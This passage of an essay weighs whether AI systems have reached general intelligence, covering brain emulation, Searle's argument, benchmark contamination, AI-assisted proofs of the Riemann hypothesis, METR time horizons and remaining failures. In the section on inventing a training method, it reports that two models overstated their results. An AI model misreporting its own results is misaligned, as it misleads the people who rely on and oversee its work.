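Every failed simulation so far has left out things biologists know to matter, such as neuropeptides, so none of these failures is evidence that brains do something uncomputable. Better evidence would require nearly complete data, including a worm's full wiring and chemistry, and simulated neurons that each responded just as the real ones did when tested alone. If the simulated worm as a whole still behaved differently, researchers would first suspect an unmeasured chemical or too coarse a model. An uncomputable process would become a serious possibility if several laboratories still found the mismatch however much detail they added, and if they could trace it to one physical process, which Penrose would expect them to find in microtubules. They would also need a physical theory, as Penrose's proposal does, to explain why no algorithm could do what that process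 does.

A fair test of a software copy of a worm's brain would be whether the program's behavior differs from the worm's by more than the worm's own behavior varies. Neurons are noisy, and the same worm does not respond identically to the same stimulus twice, so a failure to predict exactly what the worm will do next would not show that the copy is inaccurate.

Success would be easier to interpret, even with a brain much simpler than a human's. Jaeger and colleagues hold that no algorithm can do everything an organism does, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can adequately model even a single-celled microbe. A simulated worm that coped with new surroundings as well as a live one would be strong evidence against both claims. Shiu's program already weakens Landgrebe and Smith's objection that nobody could measure a brain's starting state, because it began with every neuron at rest and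 still made good predictions. But neither a worm nor a fly has general intelligence, so only an emulation of a human, or of an animal nearly as versatile, would settle whether a computer can have it.

Even if nobody ever manages to emulate a human brain, machines could still have another kind of general intelligence. AI systems already prove difficult theorems, although nobody has fully emulated a worm's nervous system in software.

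### Copying activity without understanding

Some sceptics would not accept even a perfect copy as a mind. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese operating a system of water pipes, with a valve for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man produces the right answers to questions in Chinese by following instructions about which valves to turn. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, so copying the pattern of a brain's activity is not enough for understanding.

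Whether Searle was right matters a great deal for what we would owe such a copy, and for anyone who hopes to survive as one. It matters much less for whether machines can have general intelligence, because in his story the pipes give the right answers. If a lack of understanding did limit what the copy could do, it would fail at problems the original person could solve, and researchers could test for this.

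## Whether present AI systems are already generally intelligent

If machines already have general intelligence, there is no failure to explain. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that some machines do. The four come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, and their comment appeared in *Nature* in February, before the year's most impressive results.

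### The case that it has arrived

They start from a common definition, that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". In an article for their university, Johnson explains that this requires breadth (ability in fields as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). It does not require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. A machine doesn't have to think the way people do.

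Chen and colleagues admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They propose to judge the intelligence of machines as we judge that of other people, by what they say and do. Their lowest tier of evidence is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is roughly what Turing's imitation game tests. In March 2025 other researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did real people. Turing had predicted about 30 per cent by 2000. The next tier is expert work, such as winning a gold medal at an olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers.

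Much of their comment answers objections:

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Language models only recombine their training text | Then they should fail at new problems, and often they don't |
| They make things up | People have false memories and biases too |
| They have no model of the world | Having one only takes the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| They have no body | We would call an alien intelligent even if it could only talk to us by radio |
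| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that speaks only when someone asks it a question could still be intelligent |
| They need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year |

They also accuse sceptics of asking for something harder whenever a machine does what the sceptics said it couldn't, and of ending up demanding more of machines than anyone demands of a person.

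The answer about chess is weak, because general intelligence includes the ability to learn. Someone who learned chess slowly may play just as well but will probably also be slow to learn the next game. Commenters on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, made several more complaints. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it human-centred bias when critics mention what humans do with their bodies. Another commenter wanted much more argument about goals, since forming new ones in an unfamiliar situation may be part of general intelligence.

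The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to relying on behaviour alone. A large enough look-up table, with a good reply listed for every possible conversation, could pass any typed test, and nobody would think it intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible. Even for a single message of 100 characters, with 30 symbols to choose from, it would need

30¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴⁷

entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this and says the example is about what "intelligence" means. He is right that good answers don't *define* intelligence. But a real machine is far too small to store all its answers, so it has to work most of them out. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, which assumes they are unintelligent, the very point in dispute.

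Vannacci (2026) argued in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that we can fully explain what language models do by saying that engineers optimised them to predict tokens. We have no such explanation for people, so Vannacci thought we need to appeal to intelligence only for them. By this reasoning, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Knowing how engineers trained a network also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem, just as knowing that natural selection favours more offspring doesn't explain how a person does algebra.

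### Scores and flexible competence

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make the more practical objection that high test scores are not the same as being able to cope. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of situations, especially new ones. In their view, Chen and colleagues have weakened that definition, so each side accuses the other of moving the standard.

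The first example is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with people about how reliable news sources were. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to hedge or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. Medical models have answered test questions accurately even without key information, but their answers became unstable when researchers made small changes to the questions.

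The medical result is the most worrying of these, because a model that scores well without the information it needs must be using a shortcut, which might fail with a real patient. The pigeon result shows only that the same behaviour can have different causes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. This is weak evidence about AI's ability, since companies can take many years to reorganise their work around a new tool.

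These critics think machines have not achieved AGI yet, which is compatible with a gap in methods. None of them claims that AGI is impossible, and Vannacci says explicitly that it may be possible.

### Tests with leaked answers

Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which includes many test questions and their answers. A model may therefore score well because the answers were in its training data, a problem called *contamination*. Landgrebe and Smith argue that, because of contamination, rising scores are poor evidence of general intelligence.

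Their main example is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real software problems from the website GitHub. A program passes if its repair satisfies the tests that came with the software. By February 2026, the best models were scoring nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked. That month, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on this set. Its staff had examined 138 of the problems and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer version that uses unpublished code, leading models at first scored about 23 per cent.

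This is good evidence of contamination, but the figures overstate its effect. OpenAI examined only problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, so the 59.4 per cent found to be flawed does not represent the whole set. Some of the flawed tests rejected working repairs, which makes models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder problems, so leaked answers explain only part of the lower scores.

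They also cite models that could guess incorrect answer options researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to do without having seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith explain this with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adds that existing benchmarks don't cover everything general intelligence needs, so even an honest high score wouldn't prove that a model is generally intelligent.

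### Theorems that nobody had proved

New theorems are a good test of how much contamination explains, because their proofs cannot have leaked into the training data. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, in which the blowup needs no outside force. They too had a great deal of help from AI. The article also reports that Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

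The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns prime numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any number x. There are 37,607,912,018 below a trillion, and the formula gives about 38,000 too many. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the error is less than

√x × ln x / 8π

which for a trillion is about 1.1 million. Computers can confirm this for one number at a time, but only a proof can cover all of them.

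Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, in the day after the proof's release, volunteers confirmed that the code proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled it. Several proof checkers, some written independently in different programming languages, also accepted the result. Aaronson writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians have had to withdraw several AI results that lacked this kind of check, but none that had it.

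Leaked answers may have inflated many scores, but they cannot explain all of the models' success, because the models can also solve hard problems whose answers nobody knew.

It is less clear how much present AI systems can do alone. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The work took months. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician.

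Requiring a machine to prove the Riemann Hypothesis without help sets the standard too high. No mathematician had managed it alone in 167 years, so a machine can have human-level intelligence and still need help with the proof. Better evidence of independence came in October, when OpenAI released 377 mathematical results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that most of them came from a single prompt. People still chose the problems, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that human researchers continue to set the agenda.

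Marcus's other, more serious objection is that success in mathematics might not carry over to medicine or business. Lean checks each step of a proof immediately, much as Ashby's easier puzzle gives feedback on each switch. Medicine and business have no comparable check, and a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment was right.

### Whether sceptics have retreated

Because Marcus wrote both before and after the Riemann proof, we can also use it to check the charge that sceptics keep retreating. In their earlier reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus played down AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, saying that some had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. That objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark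 that it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters did not expect a proof until 2035.

The charge that Marcus is retreating is only partly fair. He has lost one argument, but the two objections he raised in November were not new. The earlier reply already included the objection that models depend on people to set problems and correct mistakes, and Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that AI would advance fastest where a computer can check the answers.

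Sceptics are sometimes right to change the test, too. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won without it, so it made sense to stop using chess as a test. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue, as a feat of brute force that may not lead to much else. The comparison is unconvincing, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general-purpose model.

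Quattrociocchi and colleagues had also said, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, that the Erdős solutions mostly combined known techniques. Nobody can yet tell whether that is true of the Riemann proof, because nobody understands it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages, after admitting that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. Even if the proof combines old techniques, doing that well enough to settle the most famous problem in mathematics takes considerable intelligence.

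### Longer tasks and paid work

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task they can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its *time horizon*. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, which is a little over six doublings away:

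log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2

At the same rate, models would reach tasks of that length in less than two years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and succeeding half the time is not good enough for most employers. The tasks in the latest results also have checkable answers, so Marcus's objection applies to them too. However, METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

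The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work because it uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The score is the proportion of projects on which judges rate an AI agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index was introduced. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

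This result is evidence against the complaint that AI does well only on artificial tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had relied partly on analyses from 2023 to argue that models could do only a small fraction of most jobs. The score rose sixteenfold in about a year, even though no computer program can certify a good animation or floor plan the way Lean certifies a proof. Clients would still reject most of the work. But the models were compared with a specialist on each project, and an architect who had to animate a video would probably fail too. A model that matches specialists on two in five projects across many trades may be more versatile than any one freelancer, but less reliable than a freelancer who specializes in the job at hand.

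### Where models still fail

Models also make mistakes that few people would. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues at Google in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers built them from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86 per cent when a question counted only if they got it and its close variants right on every try.

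A question that a model always gets wrong counts against it on both measures. Since these models miss only about 3 per cent on a single try, most of the 14 per cent they fail under the stricter rule must be questions they usually get right. Occasional random slips would be enough to cause such a drop. A model with a 97 per cent chance of being right each time would get five tries out of five with a probability of

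0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

Slips like these matter in long jobs. At the same error rate, a model would get through 50 steps without a mistake only about 22 per cent of the time, so it has to detect and correct its mistakes. METR's results suggest that models have become much better at this.

Visual perception is a more specific weakness, causing 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

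To test whether models could do original research, the research group Epoch AI asked two of them to invent a way of training AI as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Most people couldn't invent a training method either, so this doesn't show that models lack human-level general intelligence. But the models did badly even though they could measure how well each idea worked, so being able to check results is not always enough for them to succeed. One likely reason is that a training experiment is much slower and more expensive than checking a line of a proof in Lean.

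Household robots lag well behind. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never entered, though they often made mistakes. That October a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried Neo, a $20,000 robot from the company 1X. Even with a person operating it remotely, it took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. How much this matters depends on whether general intelligence includes manual skill.

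Language models also still have trouble storing new long-term memories. One commenter on Daily Nous compares them to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe trouble forming new memories but whom we still regard as generally intelligent. This is a fair point about intelligence at a given moment, but someone with the syndrome would struggle to learn a new job, and that kind of learning is a large part of what makes people versatile.

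*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and answers their question both yes and no. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues against placing people and machines on a single scale. Chen and colleagues have a good case for problems that are posed as text and take hours or days, but their conclusion is premature for work that someone has to learn over months.

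### Which weaknesses are shrinking

Weaknesses that come from a gap in methods should shrink with time and resources.

| Ability | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Paid freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Time horizon, mostly on software tasks | About 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
| Easy questions, right every time | None | 86% (November 2026) |
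| Inventing a training method | None | 15% of the human gain (October 2026) |

Both abilities that researchers have measured more than once improved quickly, and so did performance on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. A weakness can look fundamental simply because nobody has fixed it yet. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) described "persistent fundamental limitations", including trouble combining rules, but by November models had nearly solved those puzzles.

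The other two abilities have only one result each, so nobody can say whether they are improving. *Humanity's First Exam* will be easy to repeat, provided its questions stay out of training data. Epoch AI's test is harder to repeat. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better, but their training data had already included the human method, and they still did not fully solve the task. To measure whether models are getting better at inventing things, Epoch AI will need a different human invention each time, one too recent to appear in any model's training data.
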